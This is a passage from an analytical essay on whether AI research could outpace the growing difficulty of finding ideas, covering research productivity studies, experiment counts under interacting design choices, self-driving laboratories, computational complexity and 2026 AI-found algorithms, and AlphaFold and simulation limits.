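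This is good evidence that firms have not become worse at producing patents, but weaker evidence about ideas, because many ideas never become patents, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the law can change what can be patented. The results also depend on which firms are in the sample. Among publicly listed companies, the simple count of patents per research dollar fell, though quality-adjusted measures rose. Slow adoption can't explain the result for chips, since Bloom and colleagues counted transistors on chips that companies had already made.

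*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the return on an extra dollar of research doubled for American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. Research can become more profitable even as it becomes less productive, because a 1 percent better chip is worth far more to a company that sells a billion chips than to one that sells a million. Managers therefore wouldn't necessarily have cut their research budgets if research productivity had been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for private firms, though the paper argues that they would have noticed the decline and done so.

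According to Ando and colleagues, higher returns have failed to speed up overall growth because each firm's research makes its rivals' products obsolete sooner. Nokia, for example, dropped its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones. Part of one firm's return is another firm's loss, so adding up the returns exaggerates how much technology improved.

Some of the fall in research productivity may also be temporary. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people went into research first, so a growing research sector had to recruit less able ones. Using earnings data, they estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. If so, part of the decline in productivity should stop when the research sector stops growing relative to the rest of the economy. This effect would also matter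 much less for research done by AI, since all copies of a program are equally able.

These studies mostly measure different things, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity that do not rise and fall together. None of the studies finds that a constant research effort has sustained growth. Even in the data that Fort and colleagues use, research spending tripled while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

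### What happens if effort stops growing

So far, rising effort has made up for falling research productivity in chips and crops, and partly made up for it in the economy as a whole. *Long Stagnation*, a set of notes on the subject, therefore warns that difficulty alone predicts very little, because problems may get exponentially harder while the resources for solving them also grow exponentially. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* goes further and argues that over most of history, people got better at finding ideas faster than ideas got harder to find.

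The formula gives an idea of what would happen if effort stopped growing. With constant effort, a technology that is growing at a rate *g* today improves over *t* years by a factor of

(1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*)

For chips, with *β* at 0.2 and *g* at 0.35, the formula gives a 14-fold increase in the number of transistors in ten years, compared with 32-fold if the number had kept doubling every two years. After twenty years the factors are 80 and about 1,000. Progress would slow a good deal but never stop, because the formula has no upper limit. Real chips may well have one, since transistors can't shrink for ever.

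The number of human researchers can't keep doubling for very long. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. The world has about nine million researchers. If their number doubled every 13 years, there would be over nine billion after 130 years, more than the number of people now alive.

AI could supply more research effort, and the formula also predicts the effect of a single large increase. Suppose that research effort on chips suddenly grew tenfold and then stayed constant. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take about 1.4 years, the next ten years' worth would take 2.9, and the third 5.7. Chip designers would make thirty years of progress in ten, most of it early on.

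That calculation optimistically assumes that ten times the researchers make progress ten times faster. Researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some steps can't be sped up by adding people. If progress grows with the square root of effort, the same history implies a *β* of 0.1, and the first ten years' worth of progress takes 3.7 years instead of 1.4. It is hard to tell from the past record which assumption is right, because effort has never suddenly grown tenfold.

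If AI systems did the research, research effort might also grow as the technology improved. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip would provide up to twice as much computation for running AI researchers, and the next doubling would need only 15 percent more effort. At those rates progress would speed up, which contradicts the objection's fourth premise, that gains in intelligence do not exceed the growth in difficulty. But the 15 percent covers laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and more computation doesn't supply laboratories or equipment.

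Figures for the whole economy suggest the opposite. Doubling productivity might double or triple the money available for research, but the next doubling would need more than eight times as much. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs a large number of AI researchers, but if Fort and colleagues are right, the main obstacle may be something else. The group employs one of Fort's co-authors, so its support for their results isn't independent. Still, if firms already have good ideas that they fail to turn into growth, a million more researchers would mostly give them more ideas without fixing that problem.

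## How the number of experiments grows with complexity

More researchers, human or artificial, also need more experiments to learn from. Suppose an engineer designing a battery must make ten choices, each between two options, such as two electrolytes or two coatings. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 batteries. Twenty choices take about a million and thirty about a billion. Each added choice doubles the number, so *k* choices take 2ᵏ experiments. If research always required testing every combination, no realistic increase in money or talent could keep up with the growing number of experiments for long.

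The engineer can avoid this if the choices act independently, for example if a better coating helps equally with any electrolyte. She can then build one standard battery and change one thing at a time, which takes 21 batteries for 20 choices. Often only a few of the choices matter much, which JMP's *Screening Designs* calls sparsity of effects. The number of experiments can then grow more slowly than the number of choices, just as a biologist could sort through a thousand chemicals using ten mixtures.

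The number explodes when the choices interact, so that the best coating depends on the electrolyte, the electrolyte on the casing, and so on. The table gives the smallest number of batteries that would settle 20 choices if every measurement were exact:

| How the 20 choices behave | Batteries needed |
|---|---|
| Only one of them matters | 6 |
| Each acts independently | 21 |
| Pairs can also interact | 211 |
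| Groups of three can also interact | 1,351 |
| Any group can interact | 1,048,576 |

*Completely randomized designs*, from the American standards agency NIST, advises engineers with five or more settings to test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations instead of all of them, because interactions among many settings at once are usually negligible. ReliaSoft's *Plackett-Burman Designs* describes an extreme version, in which 16 experiments can screen 15 settings but can't reveal how they interact.

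Ignoring interactions can be a serious mistake, as some of NIST's example data show. The data give a result for each of the eight combinations of three settings, each low or high. On average, raising the first setting increases the result by 8.5 and raising the second increases it by 1.5. An engineer who tested only half of the combinations, in the standard balanced way, could get 9 for the first setting, which is close, but −13 for the second. The second estimate is wrong because the first and third settings interact. Raising the first increases the result by 23 when the third is low and reduces it by 6 when the third is high. With only four results, the engineer can't tell this interaction from an effect of the second setting.

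Partial feedback can make even a huge search easy. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who learns only whether the door opens needs 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average, which at one a second would take over a hundred times the age of the universe. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief needs about 500 tries. Researchers get similar feedback when a test shows which part of a design is at fault, not just that the design failed.

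### A model of linked parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how links between parts slow down trial and error. Their model treats a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Every attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw new random costs for that part and the ones that depend on it.
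4. Keep the changes if the total cost of those parts has fallen, and otherwise go back to the old design.

Suppose a technology has a single part, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Half of all attempts succeed when the current cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), so halving the cost takes about twice as many attempts in total. If three parts have to change together, all three need fairly low new costs in the same attempt. The chance of that falls with the cube of the current cost, so halving the cost takes about eight times as many attempts in total.

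In general, after a large number of attempts *m*, the cost follows

cost ∝ *m*^(−1/(*d*∗ × *γ*))

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If *γ* is 1, halving a part's cost halves the share of random designs that would be cheaper still, and if *γ* is 2, it cuts that share to a quarter.

*d*∗ is the design complexity. If every change affects the same number of parts, *d*∗ is that number. McNerney and colleagues include the part being changed in the count, so a part that engineers can redesign on its own has a *d*∗ of 1.

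In real designs, some parts have more links than others. Engineers can make a part cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest way is the one that changes the fewest parts. Each part therefore has a minimum number of parts that must change to improve it, and *d*∗ is the largest of these minimums. The part that is hardest to improve limits how fast the total cost falls, because the others keep getting cheaper until it makes up most of the cost. In one simulated design with seven parts, improving the hardest part meant changing four parts at once, while the others needed at most two. The total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when a random draw happened to improve that part.

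With *γ* at 1, the formula gives these figures:

| *d*∗ | Fall in cost when attempts double | Increase in attempts to halve the cost | Increase in attempts to cut the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

The total number of parts doesn't appear in the exponent. A machine with a thousand parts takes roughly a hundred times as long to start improving as one with ten, but if the links between parts are equally sparse, both eventually follow the same curve.

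### How well real technologies fit

Engineers have known since the 1930s that costs often fall as a power of the number of units produced. Costs typically fall 20 percent each time total production doubles, which matches the model if *d*∗ × *γ* is about 3. Nobody records how many improvements engineers have attempted, so researchers usually count units produced instead.

This match is only weak evidence for the model. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, fitting each formula to the early years and checking its forecasts against later ones. The formula in which cost falls as a power of total production forecast best, but one in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did nearly as well. Production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, the two formulas give almost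 the same curve. We also can't tell from the curve's shape whether links between parts are what slows a technology down.

A better test would compare technologies with different values of *d*∗. McNerney and colleagues proposed this test but didn't run it. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, attempted it for 27 technologies that had improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. Mapping the links between parts in something like a jet engine takes many interviews with engineers, and Basnet and Magee could find such a map for only one of their technologies. They therefore counted six words in the hundred most-cited patents for each technology, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that often appear when one part causes trouble for another.

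Technologies with fewer of these words did improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so word count accounts for about a third of the variation in the rate. In an earlier version, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation for random groups of 14 technologies and got correlations from 0.41 to 0.81, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual cases.

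The word count is a crude measure, though. Aircraft have the highest count, but CT and MRI scanners, which are also complex, have some of the lowest. Engineers in different fields may just describe their problems differently. The study gives reasonable evidence that interactions slow progress, but it can't confirm that the number of attempts needed for each halving grows as steeply as the formula predicts.

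Energy technologies show the same pattern. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) describes research by Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt on why the costs of 12 low-carbon technologies fell at different rates. They attribute the differences to design complexity and to how much engineers must adapt each project to its site. Engineers can't easily simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so they have to learn slowly from full-size plants.

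*The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that the costs of nuclear reactors have sometimes risen with experience. The model can't reproduce this, because it rejects every change that raises the cost. Part of the rise came from stricter safety rules, which changed what engineers had to build.

### Separable modules

If links between parts slow progress, engineers can speed up later progress by removing some of them. Reducing *d*∗ from 10 to 2 would mean that each halving takes 4 times as many attempts, instead of 1,024 times as many. The economist Koen Frenken told MIT News that companies should therefore spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones. Biologists simplified gene editing in this way when they moved from zinc fingers, which affect their neighbours, to the largely independent modules of TALEs.

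Modules also limit how much work a failure destroys. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, but Hora makes stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call at each step, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per finished watch and Hora about 1,200. Simon calculated that Hora was about 4,000 times as productive, but according to notes from MIT he was off by a factor of two, and the advantage is about 2,000-fold.

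Physics sometimes makes it impossible to separate a technology's parts. Basnet and Magee summarise an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information using tiny currents, so designers can isolate one part from another. In a jet engine, the parts have to match to pass power on efficiently, and their heat and vibration affect everything nearby. Limits on weight also force designers to give one part several functions. A more intelligent designer might find separations that others missed, but couldn't remove all of these links.

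### Small effects and noisy measurements

Measurements in medicine are rarely exact, because patients differ from one another. A small effect is then hard to tell from chance. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule for how many patients a trial needs:

*n* = 16 × *s*² / *d*²

*n* is the number of people in each of two groups, *s* is the standard deviation (how much individual results vary), and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect (not the *d* in *d*∗). A trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of *d*, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 by rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent and 0.84 to the 80 percent.

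A trial needs 64 people per group to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, 256 for a quarter, and 1,600 for a tenth. More effective drugs therefore need much smaller trials. If 35 percent of patients recover on a placebo and 45 percent on the drug, each group needs 384 people. If 75 percent recover on the drug, each group needs only 25. The second trial needs 50 patients in total instead of 768, so a company can recruit them much faster.

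The same arithmetic applies to refining something that already works well. If the typical improvement shrinks from 10 percent to 1 percent, researchers need a hundred times as many measurements to be sure of each one. They can reduce that number by measuring more precisely, since halving *s* cuts it to a quarter.

Interactions are harder still to detect in noisy data. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug helps women more than men by half a standard deviation. They have to compare two differences instead of two averages. This takes about 512 people in total, compared with 128 for an overall effect of the same size. If the drug's effect differs between the sexes by only a quarter of a standard deviation, they need about 2,048.

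### When the searcher can predict

The model of linked parts assumes that each new design is a random draw and that nobody learns from failures. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) notes that models of this kind also can't explain why people who make repeated attempts split into two groups whose results diverge.

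How much intelligence helps depends on what the designer can predict. Suppose *d*∗ is 10, *γ* is 1 and reaching the next halving of cost takes a million random attempts. A designer who can recognise 99 out of every 100 bad ideas on paper needs only about 10,000 experiments. The same designer needs 1,024 times as many for the halving after that, or about ten million, so the hundredfold saving is smaller than the increase from one extra halving.

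A designer who understands how the parts affect one another has a much larger advantage. She can change one part and work out how most of the others must change to suit it, so she leaves fewer to chance. If that lowers the effective *d*∗ from 10 to 3, three more halvings take 512 times as many attempts instead of about a billion times.

*Science as a map in technological search* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2004) gives some evidence from patent data that scientific research leads inventors more directly to useful combinations and steers them away from hopeless ones. The paper argues that research helps most when the parts of an invention depend strongly on each other. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a recent example, since a protein's shape depends on interactions among hundreds of amino acids. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of shapes that biologists had already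 measured, and researchers working on a new kind of material may have nothing similar.

### Letting a program choose the experiments

Automated laboratories, which researchers often call self-driving laboratories, provide the best measurements of how many experiments can be avoided by choosing better ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a program selects an experiment based on the results so far, turns it into instructions for the equipment, analyses the new data, updates its model and starts again.

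Many of these programs use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of every untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks a recipe with a high predicted result, or one whose prediction is uncertain enough that the result might be very good.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 comparisons between methods of choosing experiments, most of them between a program of this kind and random or evenly spaced choices. The median program reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments, and the reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Researchers physically ran both sets of experiments in only seven of the comparisons. The rest replayed old data or used computer models.

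Adesiji and colleagues also found that the saving tends to be larger when there are more settings to adjust. Grouping their figures suggests that this is true only up to a point:

| Settings to adjust | Comparisons | Median reduction in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 13 | 10 times |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 times |

In one of the physical tests, the saving from good choices grew as the target got harder, which suggests that they can slow the growth in work as well as reduce the amount. Researchers wanted to find the toughest version of a small barrel-shaped structure with four adjustable dimensions. They tested 600 designs on an even grid, three times each. The program matched the best of these with 18 times fewer experiments. When the target was the better design that the program eventually found, the reduction was 56 times.

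The programs' advantage over random choice was greatest after about 10 to 20 experiments per setting. For ten settings that is 100 to 200 experiments, which suggests that the number of experiments grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings rather than doubling with each one. However, these are problems where a nearly correct recipe usually gives a fairly good result. In simulations, Adesiji and colleagues found that the number of experiments rose in proportion to how steep and narrow the best region was, and that noise increased it sharply in the most difficult cases. If only one exact recipe works and all others fail completely, the program can't tell from its failed experiments whether it is getting closer.

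Random choice is also a low standard, because human researchers don't choose at random. In one comparison, 50 expert chemists and a program each tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments. The program overtook them by the fifteenth experiment and found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. On a much easier problem, where only the temperature could be adjusted, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten.

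The chemists presumably started better because they knew some chemistry, whereas the program had only experimental results to work from. Language models can supply some of that knowledge. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) reports that they can outperform the older programs. *LABO* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian optimisation and needs fewer experiments than earlier methods. Language models are also easier to apply to new subjects. *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a statistical model built for polymers needs reworking before it can help with alloys, and tests language models on four kinds of material. However, tests that replay published data may overstate how well language models perform, because the best recipes may have been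 in their training data.

Running fewer experiments doesn't always take less time. A program that picks one experiment at a time has to wait for each result before choosing the next. Suppose each experiment takes a month. A laboratory with enough equipment could run 600 at once and finish in a month, while a program that needed only 100, one after another, would take more than eight years. Choosing them in batches of 20 would take five months if the program still needed only 100, but it would probably need more experiments, since it would choose each batch with less information.

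## How the computation needed grows with the size of a problem

If a program could accurately calculate the result of an experiment, nobody would need to run the experiment. Whether such a calculation is practical depends on scaling, which is how fast the resources it needs grow with the size of the problem. If a calculation on *n* items takes *n*³ steps, doubling the number of items multiplies the number of steps by eight. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single item doubles the number of steps.

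The table shows how much larger a problem a faster computer can solve in the same time:

| Steps needed | Example | Computer 1,000 times faster | Computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Reading through a list | 1,000 times larger | A million times larger |
| *n*³ | The textbook method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of towns | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
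| *n*⁷ | Accurate quantum chemistry | 2.7 times larger | 7.2 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices | 10 more choices | 20 more choices |

Computer scientists call the growth in computation polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*⁷, and exponential if *n* is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Polynomial growth can still limit which problems are practical to solve. The *n*⁷ in the table is for coupled cluster, which chemists often use as the standard for judging other methods. A computer a thousand times faster would let a chemist go from molecules of 20 atoms to molecules of about 54.

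A better method can help far more than a faster computer. Electrons at opposite ends of a large molecule hardly affect each other, so chemists developed versions of coupled cluster that treat distant pairs more roughly. For large molecules, the computation these versions need grows almost in proportion to the molecule's size. In 2013 chemists in Germany used one on a small protein with 644 atoms. If the computation had grown as *n*⁷, going from 20 atoms to 644 would have taken about 36 billion times as much. These versions work less well for molecules whose electrons interact strongly, which is one reason chemists want quantum computers.

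### NP-hard problems

Some problems have no known polynomial-time method, and most computer scientists think that none exists. In graph colouring, for example, the input is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and the task is to colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A program can check a proposed colouring quickly by looking at each line once, but finding a colouring that uses the fewest colours can be extremely slow.

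P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed answers it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would give a polynomial method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate other problems into it. They have done so for thousands of problems, including graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. No one has proved whether P and NP are different. If they are, no amount of intelligence will find a polynomial method for an NP-hard problem, because none exists.

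A commenter under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* used this to argue that self-improvement could soon require a very large amount of computation. To improve itself, an AI system needs better chips and software. Laying out a circuit involves versions of the travelling salesman problem. Managing memory involves graph colouring, because a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage slots, and two values that a program needs at the same time can't share one. In the graph, each value is a dot, each conflict is a line between two dots, and each register is a colour. If the computation needed to find the best possible design grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of parts, an AI system that made its processors a thousand times faster could perfectly optimise designs with only about ten more parts in the same time.

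The commenter also pointed out several weaknesses in the argument, and admitted to a possible bias towards thinking that their own field mattered.

These classes are limited because they describe how the number of steps grows, but not how large it is. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 steps for a problem with 100,000 items, since the number doubles with every 6,900 or so extra items. A polynomial algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps already needs more than 10³⁰ when *n* is 2.

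Hard cases may also be rare. NP-hardness concerns methods that must solve every case of a problem, and the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones. For example, compilers, which turn a programmer's code into machine instructions, can assign variables to registers, the processor's fastest storage, by colouring a graph. Around 2005 several groups of researchers noticed that if a compiler first rewrites a program so that each variable gets its value in only one place, the graph always belongs to a type that a fast method can colour with the fewest possible colours. The compiler still has to decide which values to move to slower memory when the registers run out, and that remains NP-hard.

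An AI system could also settle for a design that is slightly worse than the best one. In the 1980s, engineers at Bell Laboratories wanted a short route for a laser that had to visit 85,900 points on a chip. By 2004, a program written by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun had found the shortest route. Other researchers proved in 2006 that no route was shorter, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. An engineer doesn't need the proof, and ordinary programs can get within a few percent of the shortest route in seconds.

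Another reader replied that hardware and software have already improved quickly. This is strong evidence, since human engineers face the same NP-hard problems and still doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years for decades. Chip companies needed eighteen times as much research effort by the end of that period as at the start, but NP-hardness probably explains little of the increase, because engineers rarely need perfect layouts.

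### What AI systems proved in 2026

Greater intelligence can find a better algorithm, but it can't reduce the number of steps that the best possible algorithm needs. For most important problems, nobody knows how far the best known algorithm is from that minimum. In 2026, AI systems showed that better methods could overcome several limits that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

For some problems, the number of steps needed grows as a power of the input size, *n*. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* towns takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had barely improved on either, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered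 them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered.

Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into one about finding triangles in a network. They meant this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, because a fast method for it would also speed up two problems for which no one had found a fast method. Claude found a faster method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem by adapting a 1982 algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers. The original algorithm calculates every entry in the answer, while Claude's version skips the steps that matter only for unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods, without success. Because of the earlier translations, Claude's method immediately gave faster methods for dozens of other problems.

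The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, going from *n*² steps to *n*^1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the work, even if each step takes no more computation than before. The new method would halve the work only for a list of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

A more surprising result concerns satisfiability, the problem of making a set of yes-or-no choices that meets a list of rules. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule specifies an answer for up to three of the choices and is met if at least one of those answers is chosen. Since 1999 computer scientists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. The algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power that eventually grows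 more slowly than *n*, the number of choices. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result.

Neither result settles whether P equals NP, because the computation needed still isn't polynomial. OpenAI's algorithm also saves no computation on any problem that fits in a computer's memory. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules, a number with 39,457 digits.

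Some of the other improvements are larger. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists an OpenAI result that lowers the exponent for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers from about 2.37 to 2.25. With a million rows, the multiplication would take about a fifth as many steps if the overhead stayed the same. But it usually doesn't, and the earlier algorithms with exponents below 2.4 had so much overhead that nobody used them in practice. Gidney's redesign of the factoring circuit, which needs a twentieth as many qubits, was far more useful to engineers than any of these lower exponents.

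AI systems also proved that some problems are as hard as people feared. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, about puzzles in which each rule links two variables and allows only one value of the second for each value of the first. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some set of values satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no set of values satisfies more than a small fraction of them. OpenAI published a proof in October 2026.

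The Unique Games Conjecture matters because it implies limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to some problems. Suppose a chip designer must divide the parts of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning the parts at random puts half of the links between the groups on average. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Aaronson explains that, if the conjecture is true, one standard technique already gives the best guarantee that any fast algorithm can for a large family of optimisation problems.

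Other problems are much harder to approximate. In September 2026 Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a proof of a weaker relative of Khot's conjecture. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, they showed that when three colours are enough for a graph, finding a colouring is NP-hard even if the program may use any fixed number of extra colours. A compiler with a hundred registers would therefore have no fast general method for fitting in a program that needs only three.

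Compilers still work in practice because their graphs are rarely that hard. These results rule out only fast methods that work for every possible input, and only if P and NP differ. They don't prevent a program from getting 99 percent of the best answer on the inputs it receives. A more intelligent designer can look for features that make its own problem easy, or change the design to make it easy, as the compiler does when it rewrites a program. Complexity theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will find perfect solutions to everything, but only a weak reason to expect self-improvement to stall soon.

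### Felten's argument from chess

Computation can have diminishing returns even when nobody needs a perfect answer. The computer scientist Edward Felten argued this in 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. From the 1980s onwards, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, although computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. If each doubling of the inputs adds the same number of Elo points, playing strength grows only with the logarithm of the inputs.

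Felten asked what would happen if designing intelligent machines were like playing chess. The rate at which intelligence *I* improves would then be proportional to its own logarithm:

d*I*/d*T* = *k* × log *I*

The solution grows roughly like *T* log *T*, where *T* is time. Between time 1,000 and time 2,000, intelligence would increase by a factor of about 2.2, only slightly more than the doubling that linear growth would give. Intelligence would not explode, even though each machine was better at designing machines than the one before.

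This conclusion depends heavily on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If each doubling of the inputs adds 60 points, it multiplies the odds by 1.41, so the odds grow with the square root of the inputs. If the odds were the right measure of a machine's skill as a designer, *I* would improve at a rate proportional to √*I* and so grow like *T*². At 120 points per doubling, the odds would double each time the inputs did, and *I* would grow exponentially.

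Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, which is reasonable for chess, but nobody knows whether a gain of 100 Elo points corresponds to a fixed amount of progress in chip design or a fixed percentage improvement. The same uncertainty came up when DeLong questioned whether researchers should be expected to improve chips by a constant percentage each year. Felten accepts that we can't know whether machine design resembles chess, though he finds it very plausible. His example refutes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it can't show which growth rate to expect instead.

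### AlphaFold and the cost of simulating a protein

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Biologists often measure this shape by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which can take months or years. In principle they could calculate the shape instead, since physicists have good approximate rules for the forces between atoms.

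A simulation of protein folding has to move every atom, including those in the surrounding water, in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps. Around 2010, the company D. E. Shaw Research built a special supercomputer, Anton, that could simulate that much time for a small protein in two or three months. Its simulations folded a dozen small, fast-folding proteins, nearly all into the right shape. But some proteins take a second or more to fold. At Anton's speed, simulating one second would have taken more than 150 years, and longer for a large protein.

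Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. In a 2020 competition to predict newly measured structures that the organisers had kept secret, its typical error was about a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's error was nearly three times as large. Training AlphaFold took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, and it can predict the shape of a medium-sized protein in minutes.

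AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. At roughly $100,000 per structure, a figure the archive's managers have used, determining them all again would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold's accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, so it also depended on cheap DNA sequencing. In 1990 the archive held only about 500 structures, far too few to train the same program.

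The history of AlphaFold therefore supports both sides of the argument about experiments. Biologists can now look up predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, almost none of which have been measured in experiments. But the program could replace those experiments only because it was trained on the results of five decades of similar ones. A predicted shape alone also doesn't show how tightly a drug will bind to the protein or whether the drug will harm the patient.

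Protein folding also shows that a problem's worst case can be a misleading guide to the computation needed in practice. Finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in simplified models that place each amino acid on a grid. Most real proteins fold within seconds or minutes, presumably because evolution favours those that do, so AlphaFold does not have to solve the hardest cases.

### Simulations that still fall short

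Climate scientists know the equations for moving air, but don't have enough computing power to solve them in the detail they need. Their models divide the atmosphere into cells that are typically tens of kilometres wide, but the air currents that form low clouds can be only a hundred metres across. Halving the width of the cells takes about eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many cells and the time steps must be half as long. Narrowing them from 50 kilometres to 100 metres would take about 125 million times as much, even without making the layers of air thinner. The models therefore use approximate rules for clouds, and variation in these rules is a major reason forecasts of global warming differ.

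AI programs trained on about forty years of weather records can match or beat the best physics models at forecasting the next ten days, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Predicting climate this way is harder because a program can learn from past records only to the extent that the future resembles them, and there are no records of modern weather under twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide.

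Biologists often lack the measurements a simulation needs. In 2012 researchers at Stanford University published a simulation of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours on an ordinary processor, roughly as long as the real cell takes. But the model needed more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications, and the researchers had to take many of them from other species. The model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene about 79 percent of the time. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and nobody has measured how fast most of the reactions between those proteins happen inside a living cell.

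## What AI has and has not sped up so far

Mathematicians can finish a proof by thinking of it and checking it, without taking measurements inside living cells, building a factory or running a clinical trial. If physical work is a bottleneck that thinking can't remove, AI should have sped up mathematics much more than drug development or construction. Comparing fields also tests the objection's fourth premise, that gains in intelligence do not outrun the growing difficulty of research.

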